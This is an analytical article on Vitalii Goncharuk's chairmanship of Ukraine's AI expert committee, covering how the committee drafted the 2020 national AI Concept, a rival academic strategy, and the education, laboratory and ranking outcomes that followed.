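# Vitalii Goncharuk's chairmanship of Ukraine's AI expert committee

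## Who founded the committee and what powers it had

The Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence is a group of unpaid specialists who advise Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry set it up by order No. 28 of 21 December 2019, a few months after the ministry was created under its first minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. The entrepreneur Vitalii Goncharuk chaired the committee in its first years. Its main product under him was the draft of the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, a national policy document that the Cabinet of Ministers approved on 2 December 2020. Official documents confirm the order, the approval and Goncharuk's title. Goncharuk himself is the main source for how the committee came about and how he chose its members.

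### The chairman

Goncharuk was born in Odesa in 1983, according to *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. Rebellion Research's *Ai in Ukraine* (2021) and a speaker's biography from the conference AI Ukraine both give his background as applied mathematics and business administration, and both date his company, Augmented Pixels of Palo Alto, California, to 2011. The company made visual navigation software, which lets a drone, a robot or a pair of augmented-reality glasses map its surroundings and locate itself on the map as it moves. The American chip maker Qualcomm bought it in 2022. Since 2014 Goncharuk had also organised EECVC, a yearly computer vision conference in Ukraine's AI community that he calls the largest AI conference in Eastern Europe.

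His public posts were all unpaid. A later biography, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, lists the chairmanship (2019–2022), a seat on the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI, 2020–2021), and a role as adviser to Oleksii Reznikov, then a deputy prime minister and later minister of defence. CAHAI brought together representatives of the member states to study whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI. The Council of Europe's *Members of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, dated 29 November 2021, lists him as one of Ukraine's four members.

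His name can complicate searches. He signs his English articles "Vitaliy Goncharuk", the Council of Europe writes "Vitalii", and the standard romanisation of the Ukrainian surname is "Honcharuk". He is not Oleksii Honcharuk, who was prime minister when the ministry issued order No. 28 and left office in March 2020.

### From an industry group to a ministry order

Goncharuk traces the committee to an informal group of industry professionals who began working together in 2013 to build up an AI ecosystem in Ukraine. In *Ukraine's roadmap to an artificial intelligence future*, an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, he wrote that many of the people behind the national policy had belonged to this group (Goncharuk, 2021). He does not name the group or its participants, so the date and the continuity between the group and the committee depend on his account.

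Goncharuk describes the committee's founding in more detail in *How to develop an AI Government Strategy for Emerging Country (Ukraine)*, an essay he wrote on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, within about three months of the Concept's approval. He says that in 2019 he and "a team of proactive tech enthusiasts" initiated the committee together with the ministry, where he names Fedorov and his deputies Oleksandr Borniakov and Valeriia Ionan. They acted partly out of concern, he says, that if people from the industry did not take charge of AI policy, somebody with no experience of AI might, and would produce a strategy that nobody could carry out.

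The ministry's shorter account omits this prehistory. On 22 May 2020 a state library service relayed a ministry announcement in the National Repository of Academic Texts' *Обговорення Концепції розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020), a notice on the public discussion of the Concept. According to the notice, the ministry created the expert committee and drafted the Concept. Neither Goncharuk nor any outside initiative appears in it, but such a short official notice would be unlikely to credit volunteers. The two accounts are compatible, since an outside group could well have proposed the committee even though only the ministry could establish it.

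The order is from December 2019, but a second notice, National Repository of Academic Texts' *Каталог українських освітніх програм у сфері штучного інтелекту* (2020) (on a catalogue of Ukrainian degree programmes in AI), says the committee was formed at the beginning of 2020. Most likely, the order created the committee on paper just before the new year and the ministry filled the seats in the following weeks. Goncharuk's remark that the national policy took ten months, rather than the two years he had expected, supports this, since ten months before the Cabinet's approval on 2 December 2020 was early February. The "2019" in his biography therefore fits the approach to the ministry and the order, which came before the committee probably started work in early 2020.

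### Who sat on it

Goncharuk writes that he selected the core team himself and required candidates to have practical, up-to-date experience in AI and an international record and visibility. He thought this saved time, because people with similar experience had fewer misunderstandings to clear up, and protected the work from what he calls the "old system", meaning the established bureaucracy.

Goncharuk also wanted to keep certain institutions out of the committee. In his Futurium essay, he warns against "cargo cult" institutions, meaning those that have AI in their name but have had no success in thirty or forty years. He does not name them, but he thought they would have drawn the committee into long debates about "General AI", which he considered absurd. Another of his rules was to immediately remove anyone with a potential conflict of interest. He seems to have meant foreign interests,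 since he contrasts "national" interests with "external" ones. He does not say how the rule applied to founders of private AI companies, although he was one himself. His company had its head office in California and several research offices in Ukraine.

The ministry's description, given in the June 2020 notice from the National Repository of Academic Texts, is looser. It lists members from business, Ukrainian and foreign IT companies, and health care and medicine. It matches Goncharuk's account in the weight it gives industry, but it adds health care and does not mention universities or civil society groups. The committee may still have had academics, since a person can work for a company and teach, but the ministry clearly wanted to advertise the industry members.

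No full list of the committee's first members has been found. The closest substitute is the participant list in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), which covers a CAHAI session held online on 15–17 December 2020, two weeks after the Cabinet approved the Concept. Among Ukraine's eight participants, it lists Goncharuk as head of the expert committee and Dmytro Nikandrov and Olga Kravtsova as members, so three people are documented as being on the committee in 2020. The CAHAI list of November 2021 describes Nikandrov as engineering director at a company called VGS, which is the sort of background both Goncharuk and the ministry describe. Goncharuk also mentions "30 internal experts" who reviewed the draft policy, but he never says that they made up the committee.

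The same delegation included Volodymyr Behei, "Head of Expert Group on AI" at the ministry. Despite the similar title, this was almost certainly a different job from Goncharuk's. An expert group in a Ukrainian ministry is normally a unit of civil servants inside a directorate, and the delegation also included the head of another one, on child safety online. The ministry therefore seems to have had its own staff working on AI alongside the volunteers.

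Later membership lists do not help identify the founding experts. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's current page, *AI Committee*, lists 35 people under a different chairman, Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University, including many lawyers, academics and heads of non-profit organisations. Goncharuk, Nikandrov and Kravtsova are all absent. Behei and Hordii Rumiantsev, another member of the 2020 delegation, are on the list, but in December 2020 the Council of Europe listed both men under the ministry and gave neither a role on the committee. Inferring the original membership from the current list would therefore wrongly count two of the ministry's people as founding experts. The page now invites applications from anyone who wants to contribute, whereas Goncharuk picked his core team himself.

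### What the regulation allowed

A regulation sets out the committee's tasks, rights and procedure. The public text is a 2023 revision, later than the years Goncharuk's biography gives for his chairmanship, and the 2019 original may have differed on any point. Some of the rules are consistent with what other documents show for 2020 and 2021, but there is no such evidence for the rest.

The committee's two most important rights are to see draft legal acts, which lets it comment before a text is final, and to propose projects, which lets it put something on the ministry's agenda without waiting for a request. There is no direct evidence that the committee held either right in this form in 2020, but it was certainly doing this kind of work. The clearest example is the draft Concept. A smaller one is the catalogue of degree programmes, for which the committee's experts checked whether each programme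 met the criteria and whether its specialised courses dealt with AI.

Under the regulation, the chairman is elected for a two-year term. Goncharuk does not mention an election in his account. He describes himself as an initiator who chose his colleagues, so if there was a vote at the start, the voters were largely people he had brought in. A two-year term fits his dates rather well. Counted from the order, it would have ended in December 2021, and the Council of Europe still listed him as head at the end of November. Counted from the beginning of 2020, when the ministry says it formed the committee, it would have run into 2022, the last year in his biography. However, this match does not show that the rule already existed.

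The chairman has a say over new members under the same text. In 2020 Goncharuk plainly had at least that much influence, whether or not a rule gave it to him. That power is considerable in a small body that decides by majority vote, because new members can change the majority.

The regulation also calls for quarterly meetings. Nothing from 2020 confirms either this rule or the one on voting. Four meetings a year would also not reflect how the early committee worked, since Goncharuk recalls "daily communications" with reviewers and government bodies while the policy was being prepared. He advises others in his position to use proper tracking systems because spreadsheets are inadequate.

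### Advisory to whom

None of these rights let the committee decide anything for the state. It could recommend and draft measures, but a majority vote of its members did not bind the ministry, which could accept, change or ignore the advice. For the degree catalogue, the committee's experts checked the programmes and the ministry issued the catalogue. The Concept, as a national policy, also needed the Cabinet's approval, and only the ministry could submit it. Any influence Goncharuk had therefore depended on Fedorov and his deputies wanting what the committee produced.

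The English and Ukrainian names in the documents from 2020 and 2021 omit the word "advisory" and use only "expert committee". The word appears in *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence*, a defence paper from August 2023 by one of the committee's working groups, and on the ministry's current page. The longer name probably did not reflect a loss of power, since nothing suggests that the earlier committee could issue binding decisions.

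Goncharuk's biography differs from the other sources on whom the committee advised. It calls him chairman of the "Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee of Ukraine" and places that committee "under the Cabinet of Ministers". Order No. 28, both Council of Europe lists and the working group's 2023 paper, which is on the same website as the biography, place it at the ministry. Goncharuk signed his Futurium essay as head of the committee, with the ministry's name in brackets after the title.

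Ukraine's Cabinet can create its own advisory bodies, which advise the government as a whole. A committee created by a ministry's order advises that ministry, and its proposals reach other ministers only if the ministry passes them on. The biography therefore misstates the committee's legal position and makes the chairmanship sound one level higher than it was. This may be an innocent simplification, since the minister sat in the Cabinet, the Cabinet approved the committee's best-known text, and an English-speaking reader may not care which office stood in between.

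## How the committee's draft became government policy

By Goncharuk's account, the committee drafted the Concept in the first months of 2020. The ministry opened it for public comment in May, other ministries had agreed to it by mid-October, and the Cabinet approved it by order on 2 December. An action plan followed in 2021. The committee had the most influence at the start, when its members chose the priorities. Its influence declined at each later stage, as the text went to people who could refuse to sign it.

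### Drafting in secret

In his Futurium essay, Goncharuk advises colleagues in other emerging countries to keep the first stage of the work "as secret as possible". He believes that old bureaucracies try to block every promising document, so the committee stayed in what he calls "stealth mode" and avoided officials until it had a draft to show. He says officials would otherwise have drowned it in meetings.

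The committee's method also relied on publicity. Once the draft was public, officials had no time to adapt and could only join a discussion on the committee's terms. Goncharuk says the old bureaucracy fears publicity as a vampire fears daylight.

He gives no example of an official who tried to stop the Concept. His claim that early openness would have stalled it therefore rests on his general view of bureaucracies, and nobody can check it against what happened.

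Goncharuk's bans on conflicts of interest and on "cargo cult" institutions mattered most at this stage, because they determined who could help set the committee's priorities. The committee chose not to copy the United States or China, which had spent heavily on AI for ten to fifteen years. Goncharuk thought a country with little money should train people first and then concentrate on a few areas where it could lead the world.

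The secrecy was selective, however. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts notice of 22 May 2020, the ministry said when it published the draft that 100 industry experts had already discussed it. So a good part of the AI industry had probably seen the text, or at least its main ideas, before most officials did.

### Public comment and the other ministries

The ministry ran the public consultation, and it summarised the draft under five headings:

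- developing human capital, especially the education of AI developers;
- business that uses AI;
- adoption of AI in the public sector and the country's main industries;
- privacy, including an ethics code for the use of AI;
- cybersecurity and defence.

Training comes first, as Goncharuk wanted. But the list of areas includes the whole public sector and all the main industries, so it is much broader than the "few areas."

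At this stage the committee could still help the ministry decide which comments to accept. Neither the ministry's notices nor Goncharuk's essay gives the number of comments or identifies a resulting change. Goncharuk later wrote for the Atlantic Council that the plans were "first unveiled in late 2020", when they met considerable scepticism from a tech sector used to working without the state. He may have meant the Cabinet's approval, but it is odd for the committee's chairman to overlook a consultation central to his method. He added that the industry's first reaction to the approved text was encouraging.

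By 15 October the ministry could report that the draft had passed public discussion and that the interested central government bodies had agreed to it, according to a second notice from the National Repository of Academic Texts. A Ukrainian ministry needs this agreement before it takes a policy to the Cabinet, and each body can object to anything that affects its own field. The committee had no formal power to approve or block the draft at this stage. Its members could explain the text and suggest compromises, but the ministry had to negotiate with the other bodies.

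The agreement took less than five months from the start of the consultation, which is quick for a document that touches on defence, education and the economy. The speed could mean that Goncharuk's tactics worked, or that the other ministries saw little in the Concept that would take money or power from them.

### Do Goncharuk's numbers add up?

In his essay, Goncharuk says that 30 internal experts, 200 external experts and more than 30 government bodies reviewed the document. He adds that 24 ministries took part with three people each, "which means that more than 400 people were involved".

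The 230 experts and the ministries' 72 reviewers total 302, so the other hundred or so people in Goncharuk's count of about 400 would have to come from the government bodies. If the "more than 30" bodies include the 24 ministries, only about seven others remain, and each would have needed some fourteen reviewers. He probably counted the 30 bodies in addition to the ministries, since three people from each would bring the total close to 400. But Ukraine had only about twenty ministries in 2020, so some of his 24 must have been other kinds of agencies. About 300 is the safer figure because he may have counted those agencies twice.

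The ministry's count of 100 experts is easier to reconcile with Goncharuk's 200. The ministry was counting people who had discussed the draft before 22 May, and others could have joined during the consultation. One of the figures may also be imprecise, since neither comes with a list of names.

Goncharuk's figure of ten months fits the committee's probable start in early 2020, but it fits the period from order No. 28 to the ministries' agreement in mid-October equally well. It does not fit a literal reading of his statement that the process began in 2019 and ended with an approved document, which would have taken more than eleven months.

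### What the Cabinet approved

Fedorov presented the Concept to the Cabinet on 2 December 2020. He told ministers that the country needed a strategy clear to both the state and the private sector, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030*. The Cabinet approved the Concept for 2020–2030 and gave the ministry three months to write a plan for carrying it out.

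The ministers approved the document subject to revision, according to Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020). According to the explanatory note, it would cost the state budget 14.39 million hryvnias (roughly half a million US dollars at the time) for 2021–2023.

The Concept defines AI broadly, as any organised set of information technologies that can perform complex tasks using scientific research methods and algorithms for processing information that the system receives or generates as it works. Such a system can also build its own knowledge bases and decision-making models and find ways to reach the goals set for it. An expert system, which follows rules that people wrote, could qualify as easily as a neural network.

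Ukrinform lists five main tasks: bringing Ukrainian law on AI into line with international rules, introducing the technology, raising the level of research, providing access to databases, and making Ukraine more competitive abroad. The defence part includes command and control, unmanned vehicles and demining, analysis of intelligence and battlefield information, protection against cyberattacks, and combat simulations.

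Ukrinform's list includes law, research and data, which are not in the ministry's May summary, but omits the ethics code, which is. These differences don't show that the draft was edited. The approved text still included the ethics code, for example. The Cabinet's title did drop one word from the draft's, which referred to developing the "sphere" of artificial intelligence.

### The institute's rival strategy

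Many Ukrainian academics had a different idea of what a national AI policy should be. Their main text is *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021), a draft national strategy by the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, a state institute under the Ministry of Education and Science and the National Academy of Sciences. The draft's title page has a space for a presidential decree, so the institute was hoping for approval from the president, a higher level than the Cabinet.

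Like Goncharuk, the institute started from the fact that Ukraine had little money, but it reached almost the opposite conclusion. It argued that Ukrainian industry was too outdated to produce breakthroughs in experimental development, that applied researchers were spread over many small, uncoordinated international projects, and that their intellectual property was leaving the country. It therefore saw Ukraine's best chance in fundamental science, with one large project to unite researchers and business.

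That project was a "universal computing machine" with AI, which would replace today's computers in every industry. The institute wanted to model it on the human brain. It believed that human intelligence is a product of consciousness, so the first step towards artificial intelligence is artificial consciousness. By this it meant a process that controls the machine's decisions and takes account of its experience and of society's laws and morals. The first country to build such a machine would have a great advantage in the market. Until then, Ukraine could sell the intermediate results.

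The institute quoted the Cabinet's definition of AI in full and added its own, with a line of research for each, but it did not reject the Concept. It expected research under the Cabinet's definition to let Ukrainian scientists join most existing projects but introduce only "separate elements" of AI, while research under its own definition was supposed to deliver the breakthrough.

Shevchenko, Bilokobylsky and colleagues defended a revised version in *Regarding the Draft Strategy Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine (2022–2030)* (2022). They argued that a concept expresses only an understanding of a problem and is "not a guide to action", while a strategy always aims at a specific goal. Their strategy was meant as the next step after the Concept, with a goal that "was not and could not" be foreseen in it. They also argued that the strategy needed no extra funding, because the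 state could redirect its existing spending on computer science.

The description of a concept is fair, but by 2022 the Cabinet had already adopted an action plan for this one. The claim about funding is hard to believe for a project to replace the modern computer. The scientific case is also thin, since the institute asserted that the evolution of consciousness can already be expressed mathematically and built the whole programme on that claim.

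Still, the institute consulted more openly than the committee. Shevchenko and colleagues report ten specialised conferences between 2021 and July 2022, and letters sent with the support of the National Security and Defence Council to more than 300 organisations, including most ministries. They named 86 conference participants, only three of whom came from companies, so the institute favoured academics about as much as the committee favoured industry.

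No source shows that Goncharuk meant this institute when he warned against "cargo cult" institutions, but he and the institute did disagree about general AI, and neither looks entirely right in hindsight. He dismissed the subject as absurd, yet the government's newest draft strategy centres on general-purpose systems that can write code, reason over documents and carry out long tasks. The institute considered artificial consciousness necessary, but in the draft the ministry attributes these systems to more data, more computing power and better model designs.

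The Cabinet never approved the institute's strategy, but Digital Watch's *National Strategy for the Development of AI in Ukraine for 2021-2030*, an entry in an international catalogue of digital policy, presents it as the country's strategy.

### Was the secrecy justified?

The committee's regulation, at least in its 2023 version, makes organising public discussion one of the committee's tasks. Writing national policy in secret is hard to reconcile with that task, particularly when the writers are industry figures and the policy promises to train developers their companies would hire.

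In a narrow sense the committee met the duty, because the public could comment in May 2020, before the other ministries had agreed and long before the Cabinet voted. But outsiders could only react to priorities the committee had already chosen. An academic who thought Ukraine should put fundamental research first would have had to overturn the draft, which is much harder than influencing it before it is written.

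Goncharuk replies that an open start would have produced no document. The institute's experience gives this some support, since after ten conferences and 300 letters it had a working draft but no approval. However, unlike the institute, the committee had a minister who wanted the text and could take it to the Cabinet. The minister's backing probably explains more of the difference in outcome than secrecy does.

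A formal consultation can also achieve little. When the ministry invited comments on the 2030 strategy from 15 to 30 June 2026, only one organisation, the telecoms association TELAS, responded. According to the ministry's report on the consultation, the ministry accepted two of TELAS's three proposals, on dependence on foreign cloud services and on the powers of a future regulator, and rejected a sentence warning against a state monopoly on digital platforms.

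On balance, closed drafting was defensible for a first version, but the choice of participants is harder to defend. Goncharuk could have included a few researchers who disagreed with him and still kept the group small and discreet. Ministries that first see a policy when they are asked to review it also have less reason to carry it out later.

### What the government carried out

Goncharuk wrote in early 2021 that adopting the document "does not yet mean its implementation", and that it was not yet clear whether the plans would work.

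The Cabinet adopted the action plan later that year. According to *Action Plan for the Implementation of the Concept* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the plan ran from 2021 to 2024 and covered research, education and the use of AI in health care, public administration and the economy. Its measures included legal rules for AI policy, state support for AI in priority sectors of the economy, AI for national cybersecurity, and a list of priority tasks for defence. The committee could advise on these measures, but the ministries had to carry them out. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, during the plan's second year.

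State support for priority sectors moved slowly. In April 2024 the Cabinet approved only the concept of a state support programme to run until 2026, and told the Ministry for Strategic Industries to draft the programme itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt approves concept of state program on use of AI* (2024). The ministry's draft of the new concept had cited the 2020 Concept and reused its definition of AI. More than four years after the 2020 Concept, the programme's approval was still only planned for 2025–2027, under a broader innovation strategy called WINWIN.

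The ethics code also made no progress for several years. Goncharuk wrote, in November 2023 or later, that work on it had not yet started. Fourteen leading AI companies have since signed a voluntary code of conduct, and the government has published ten guides to responsible AI use for particular professions and sectors. These partly overlap with the national code planned in the Concept, though a promise by companies is weaker than a national code.

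The ministry published a roadmap for AI regulation in 2023 and a white paper in 2024. It plans to rely on voluntary measures first and to align Ukrainian legislation fully with the European Union's AI Act between 2027 and 2030, so the first task on Ukrinform's 2020 list is still unfinished.

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which covers developments up to June 2025, lists the Concept among the documents that give Ukraine a long-term vision for AI. The OECD praises the "collaborative approach" behind these documents as a group, so the praise is only weak evidence of how the committee wrote this one. It also describes formalising how the government manages AI as a critical challenge, and recommends a permanent body at the centre of government to coordinate the work.

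Mykhailo Yanyshivskyi was more critical in his 2025 dissertation at Lviv Polytechnic, *Формування публічної політики у сфері штучного інтелекту*, which compared Ukraine's AI policy with those of Poland and Israel. He found that Ukraine's use of AI was fragmented, with notable cases in health care and defence, and that most of it was privately funded. He recommended updating the Concept, widening the committee's powers and, later, reforming the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, which had been on the other side of the old dispute with the committee.

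### The strategy that would replace it

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has already written the Concept's successor. The English draft, *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, credits the Concept with laying the foundation of state policy and with significant progress in digital literacy, but calls the Concept's provisions "exhausted" as policy instruments and operational objectives.

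The praise for digital literacy is a little strange. Teaching people to use digital services is useful, but the policy was mainly about AI developers, industry and defence. The ministry is also judging its own work here. According to the same draft, only 4.6% of enterprises used any AI in 2025.

The draft keeps the 2020 definition of AI almost word for word and adds a separate one for an "AI system". It has four strategic goals with indicators and an operational plan for 2026–2028. The ministry has thus moved from a concept to a strategy, as the institute had urged in 2022, but the content differs greatly from the institute's because the ministry puts practical adoption first. As in 2020, there is little new money. The ministry states in its explanatory note that the strategy needs no additional budget funds.

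According to the same note, the Cabinet's order approving the strategy would repeal order No. 1556, its implementation plans and all later amendments. The Cabinet does not seem to have approved the strategy by early December 2026. Dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*, an undated article from that year, reported that the Cabinet was still preparing to approve it, and a Ukrainian version from the ministry, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, has blanks for the order's date and number. The OECD's entry, *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed the Concept as active in December 2025. Unless the Cabinet has acted without attracting notice, the Concept is still in force.

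## Goncharuk's case for a national AI ecosystem and the committee's projects

Goncharuk argued for the Concept in two English-language pieces from early 2021, an essay on Futurium and an article for the Atlantic Council, both published after the Cabinet had approved it. He never defines "ecosystem", but he seems to mean AI companies, the universities that train their staff and the customers that buy their products.

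### People first, then a few bets

The committee put training first, followed by a few chosen areas, because Goncharuk thought a strategy without such priorities would be a set of "useless declarations" in a country with little money. He expected the extra AI specialists to come mainly from better use of Ukraine's existing state education system.

He also wanted Ukraine to stop depending on outsourcing, in which local programmers write software ordered and owned by foreign clients. Outsourcing had driven the tech sector's growth for a decade, but Goncharuk thought the country now had to "move up the food chain". According to AIN.UA's *Ukraine became the third country in the region* (2019), the consultancy Deep Knowledge Analytics counted 226 AI outsourcing companies worldwide, including 26 in Ukraine, more than in any other country in Eastern or Western Europe.

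A small country also has to decide which AI to license from abroad and which to build. Goncharuk gives no general rule, but he treats defence as the clearest case for building. Weapons were becoming more autonomous, so it mattered who developed and controlled their "brains".

He named education and defence as the two most promising sectors. In education, the pandemic had pushed a generation of schoolchildren into distance learning, which created a market for teaching products that use AI. In defence, the fighting in eastern Ukraine already created demand for AI that could save soldiers' lives. Ukraine was also among the world's twelve largest arms exporters, and Goncharuk forecast that virtually all weapons systems would contain some AI by 2030, so a country that fell behind would lose its customers. His third sector was agriculture, which was large and modernising quickly. Some local startups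 in the sector had already expanded abroad.

Defence has turned out to be a good choice, though because of the war rather than exports. In the latest Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) report that Ukraine is putting considerable effort into AI for drone warfare and that other countries are following closely. The 2030 forecast still has four years to go, but "virtually all" looks too strong for a category that includes ordinary artillery.

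There is less evidence for the other two. A study of the industry, which the ministry summarised in *Ukraine ranks second in the number of AI companies* (2024), found that Ukrainian AI startups were unusually concentrated in marketing, gaming and business software, none of which Goncharuk had singled out. The count may miss some military developers, who have good reasons to stay out of public databases, but that would not explain the absence of farming and education.

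### Why should the state step in?

Goncharuk himself raised the objection that the industry had grown without significant state support, and that many people thought it was lively partly because the government had left it alone. His examples were Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, and GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers. Both were worth more than a billion dollars and had AI offices in Ukraine. Samsung, Google and Rakuten had opened AI research centres there too.

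Goncharuk argued that the policy would be more practical than earlier Ukrainian reform plans because people with experience in private companies had written it. He also argued that outsourcing could bring the country only limited progress, so the state should direct the industry's existing strength towards national priorities.

The first answer mostly suggests that the policy would do little harm, but a harmless policy can still be unnecessary. The second is better, although Goncharuk's own examples count against it, since Grammarly and GitLab both came to sell products without a national strategy. The ministry's figures also count against it. In October 2020 it said that the number of Ukrainian companies with AI experience had quadrupled in three years, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts. One could reply that Grammarly and GitLab are legally American companies and that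 a state might want the next one to stay at home, though Goncharuk doesn't make that argument.

His case is much stronger where the state is already the main actor. The state runs most universities and buys most of the weapons, so its decisions affect AI in both fields whether or not it has an AI policy. His case is weakest for agriculture, the other of his three sectors, because startups there were already succeeding and he names nothing the state would add.

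The war gave the sceptics some support. In a later Futurium article, *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, Goncharuk wrote that volunteers and private companies had done most of the work on Ukraine's military AI since 2022, because small and medium-sized countries cannot afford to build such systems in advance. The state used these systems but had not planned them.

### The catalogue of degree programmes

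The catalogue that the committee's experts checked came out in June 2020 and was meant for university applicants. A programme needed at least 40 ECTS credits of specialised courses, or 30 if it was an 18-month master's degree, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts. ECTS credits are the European measure of student workload, and a full-time year has 60.

A four-year bachelor's degree has 240 credits, so it could qualify with only a sixth of its content in AI. A master's degree of either length needed a third. The lower bar for bachelor's degrees is reasonable, since those students need a lot of mathematics and programming first, but an applicant could easily have assumed from the catalogue that a programme contained more AI than it did.

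The courses covered data analysis, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition and language processing. Universities could also use the catalogue to look for donors, employers to partner with and similar programmes elsewhere. The ministry planned to make the requirements more detailed and to let users sort the list.

By 2023, 42 Ukrainian universities offered 174 programmes that included AI or machine learning, 106 of them devoted entirely to AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The ministry said the number of such programmes grew nearly twelvefold in ten years. dev.ua reported that programmes devoted to AI more than doubled in the last five years of that period. If both figures are right, the fastest growth probably came before the committee existed. The catalogue may have helped students find a programme, but there is no sign that it led universities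 to create many.

### University laboratories

A more ambitious project was for universities to set up AI research laboratories with support from business. The committee and the Ministry of Education and Science presented this plan to universities and IT companies on 25 June 2020. The Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv already had such a laboratory, which served as the model.

The committee wanted to make such deals easier to repeat. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts, the organisers planned a standard set of contracts between universities and companies, so that a large foreign company would not have to negotiate new terms each time. They also planned events where universities would show they could host a laboratory and companies would choose the best project to invest in. This was a sensible use of an unpaid committee, whose members knew the companies and could save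 both sides some legal work at almost no public cost. No evidence has turned up that anyone finished the contracts.

Ivan Franko National University of Lviv opened a new laboratory in early 2021 with support from the committee and the education ministry, the National Repository of Academic Texts reported that March. The university planned to research machine learning, computer vision, robotics and virtual reality, start a degree programme in AI, and work with the software companies GlobalLogic and EPAM.

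The laboratory is still working. On its website, LNU AI Laboratory describes three current projects:

- measuring traffic congestion from the city's video cameras;
- locating and classifying vehicles in satellite images;
- recognising and recording surgical instruments for a hospital.

It also held a summer school in 2025 with participants from 27 countries and a winter school in 2026 with nearly 1,500 participants, and it has run a drone academy with the Ministry of Defence. This is a lot for a staff of five that includes two half-time engineers and one person who is in the army. It names the city council and a Lviv medical association as partners for its three projects, so GlobalLogic and EPAM may have mattered less than the university hoped in 2021.

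Ukraine had 31 AI laboratories in January 2024, but only six belonged to universities, according to dev.ua. Since then, KPI, the polytechnic university in Kyiv, has opened a 17-workstation laboratory in 2025 with help from the AI company DataRoot Labs, and the software company SoftServe has created one at Lviv Polytechnic, as Pavlyshyn reports in *The Department of Artificial Intelligence Systems presented the new AI Lab*. Both match the committee's basic idea of company support for a university laboratory, but nothing connects either to the committee, and companies had their own reasons to train future employees. In a later survey, the ministry's *Who is building Ukrainian AI*, AI specialists were still asking for laboratories and closer ties between universities and industry.

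After the Concept's approval, the ministry and the committee also began working with Luminate, a global philanthropic organisation that was to support their work on the AI industry, data science and national policy. The plans included laboratories in several regions and the use of AI in the justice system, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts, which gives no funding amount or timetable. No laboratory or AI system for the courts is known to have resulted from the partnership. In 2026 the ministry again promised AI for court staff, without mentioning Luminate.

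### How good were the numbers?

The ministry often cited a count of almost 150 AI companies in Ukraine at the start of 2020, the most in Eastern Europe, ahead of Poland with 110 and Belarus with 45. Ukrinform reported that Fedorov gave the Cabinet the Ukrainian total when he presented the Concept. Goncharuk used the comparison with Poland in his Atlantic Council article and credited it to the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index.

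The comparison is doubtful. According to AIN.UA, Deep Knowledge Analytics had also counted 110 companies in Poland, but that was for 2018. Its counts for the same year were 57 in Ukraine and 133 in Russia. The ministry probably compared a new Ukrainian figure with an old Polish one. The ministry's list also leaves out Russia, which had led the region in 2018.

The later study counted 243 AI companies in Ukraine at the end of 2023, second in Central and Eastern Europe to Poland's 301, according to Ukrainform's *Ukraine second in Central and Eastern Europe by number of AI companies*. These figures don't show that Ukraine had lost its lead, because the researchers must have used different definitions of an AI company. The later study found 97 Ukrainian AI companies a decade earlier, far more than Deep Knowledge Analytics found in 2018, and only 34 new ones in the last four years, which implies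 roughly 200 at the start of 2020 instead of 150. Ukraine may never have been first. But Goncharuk's argument needed only a sizeable industry to build on, which Ukraine had by any of these counts.

*Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, not AI development, and ranked Ukraine 57th. In May 2020 the ministry had said that AI could take Ukraine into the world's top ten for AI development, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts (2020). By October it was forecasting that the Concept would move Ukraine up 10 to 20 places, which would have put it between 37th and 47th. The second target was far more realistic, but the ministry did not explain how a policy document would achieve it.

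On paper, the forecast came true. In December 2025 the ministry announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that Ukraine had risen to 40th. Some of the scores were wrong, and the corrected ranking from January 2026 places Ukraine 41st of 195 countries, eighth in Eastern Europe and 16 places above its 2020 position. The ministry has since revised the claimed rise from 14 places to 13 in *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026).

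But Ukraine was still 54th a year earlier, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking*. So it gained three places in the first four years and 13 in the fifth, when Oxford Insights changed the method. The index now measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and it has 69 indicators, up from 33 in 2020. Other countries moved just as sharply in the same edition, with Spain rising from 31st to 13th and China from 23rd to 8th. Much of Ukraine's rise may therefore come from the new method, and the rest would be hard to credit to a document from 2020.

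The scores for separate areas are more useful than the rank. Iida and colleagues give Ukraine 83 out of 100 for governance and 80 for the public sector's adoption of AI, but only 40 for development and diffusion, which covers skills, the maturity of the AI industry and the spread of AI through the economy. This is Ukraine's weakest area and the one closest to the ecosystem Goncharuk argued for. The regional average for it is 36, and Poland scored 47. Ukraine did particularly badly on computing power, scoring about 11 out of 100 in the uncorrected edition, according to dev.ua's *Above Russia, but below Hungary*.

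Despite this, the ministry has kept its targets high and now wants Ukraine to be among the top three countries for AI integration by 2030.

### Regulation and risk

While Goncharuk was chairman, the committee favoured light rules and asked for "non-restrictive regulation" in its 2021 presentation. In his two pieces from that year, he wrote little about the risks of AI, apart from foreign control over weapons.

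He was much blunter in his wartime article, which he signed as head of the committee "in 2020-2022", so it probably dates from the end of his chairmanship or later. He still called human rights, ethics and privacy "truly the #1 priority", but complained that too many of the people trying to regulate AI knew about those subjects and too few knew how AI worked. He argued that wars are won with technology, infrastructure and skilled people, and that Western countries that want to compete with China should move some of their effort from regulation to building.

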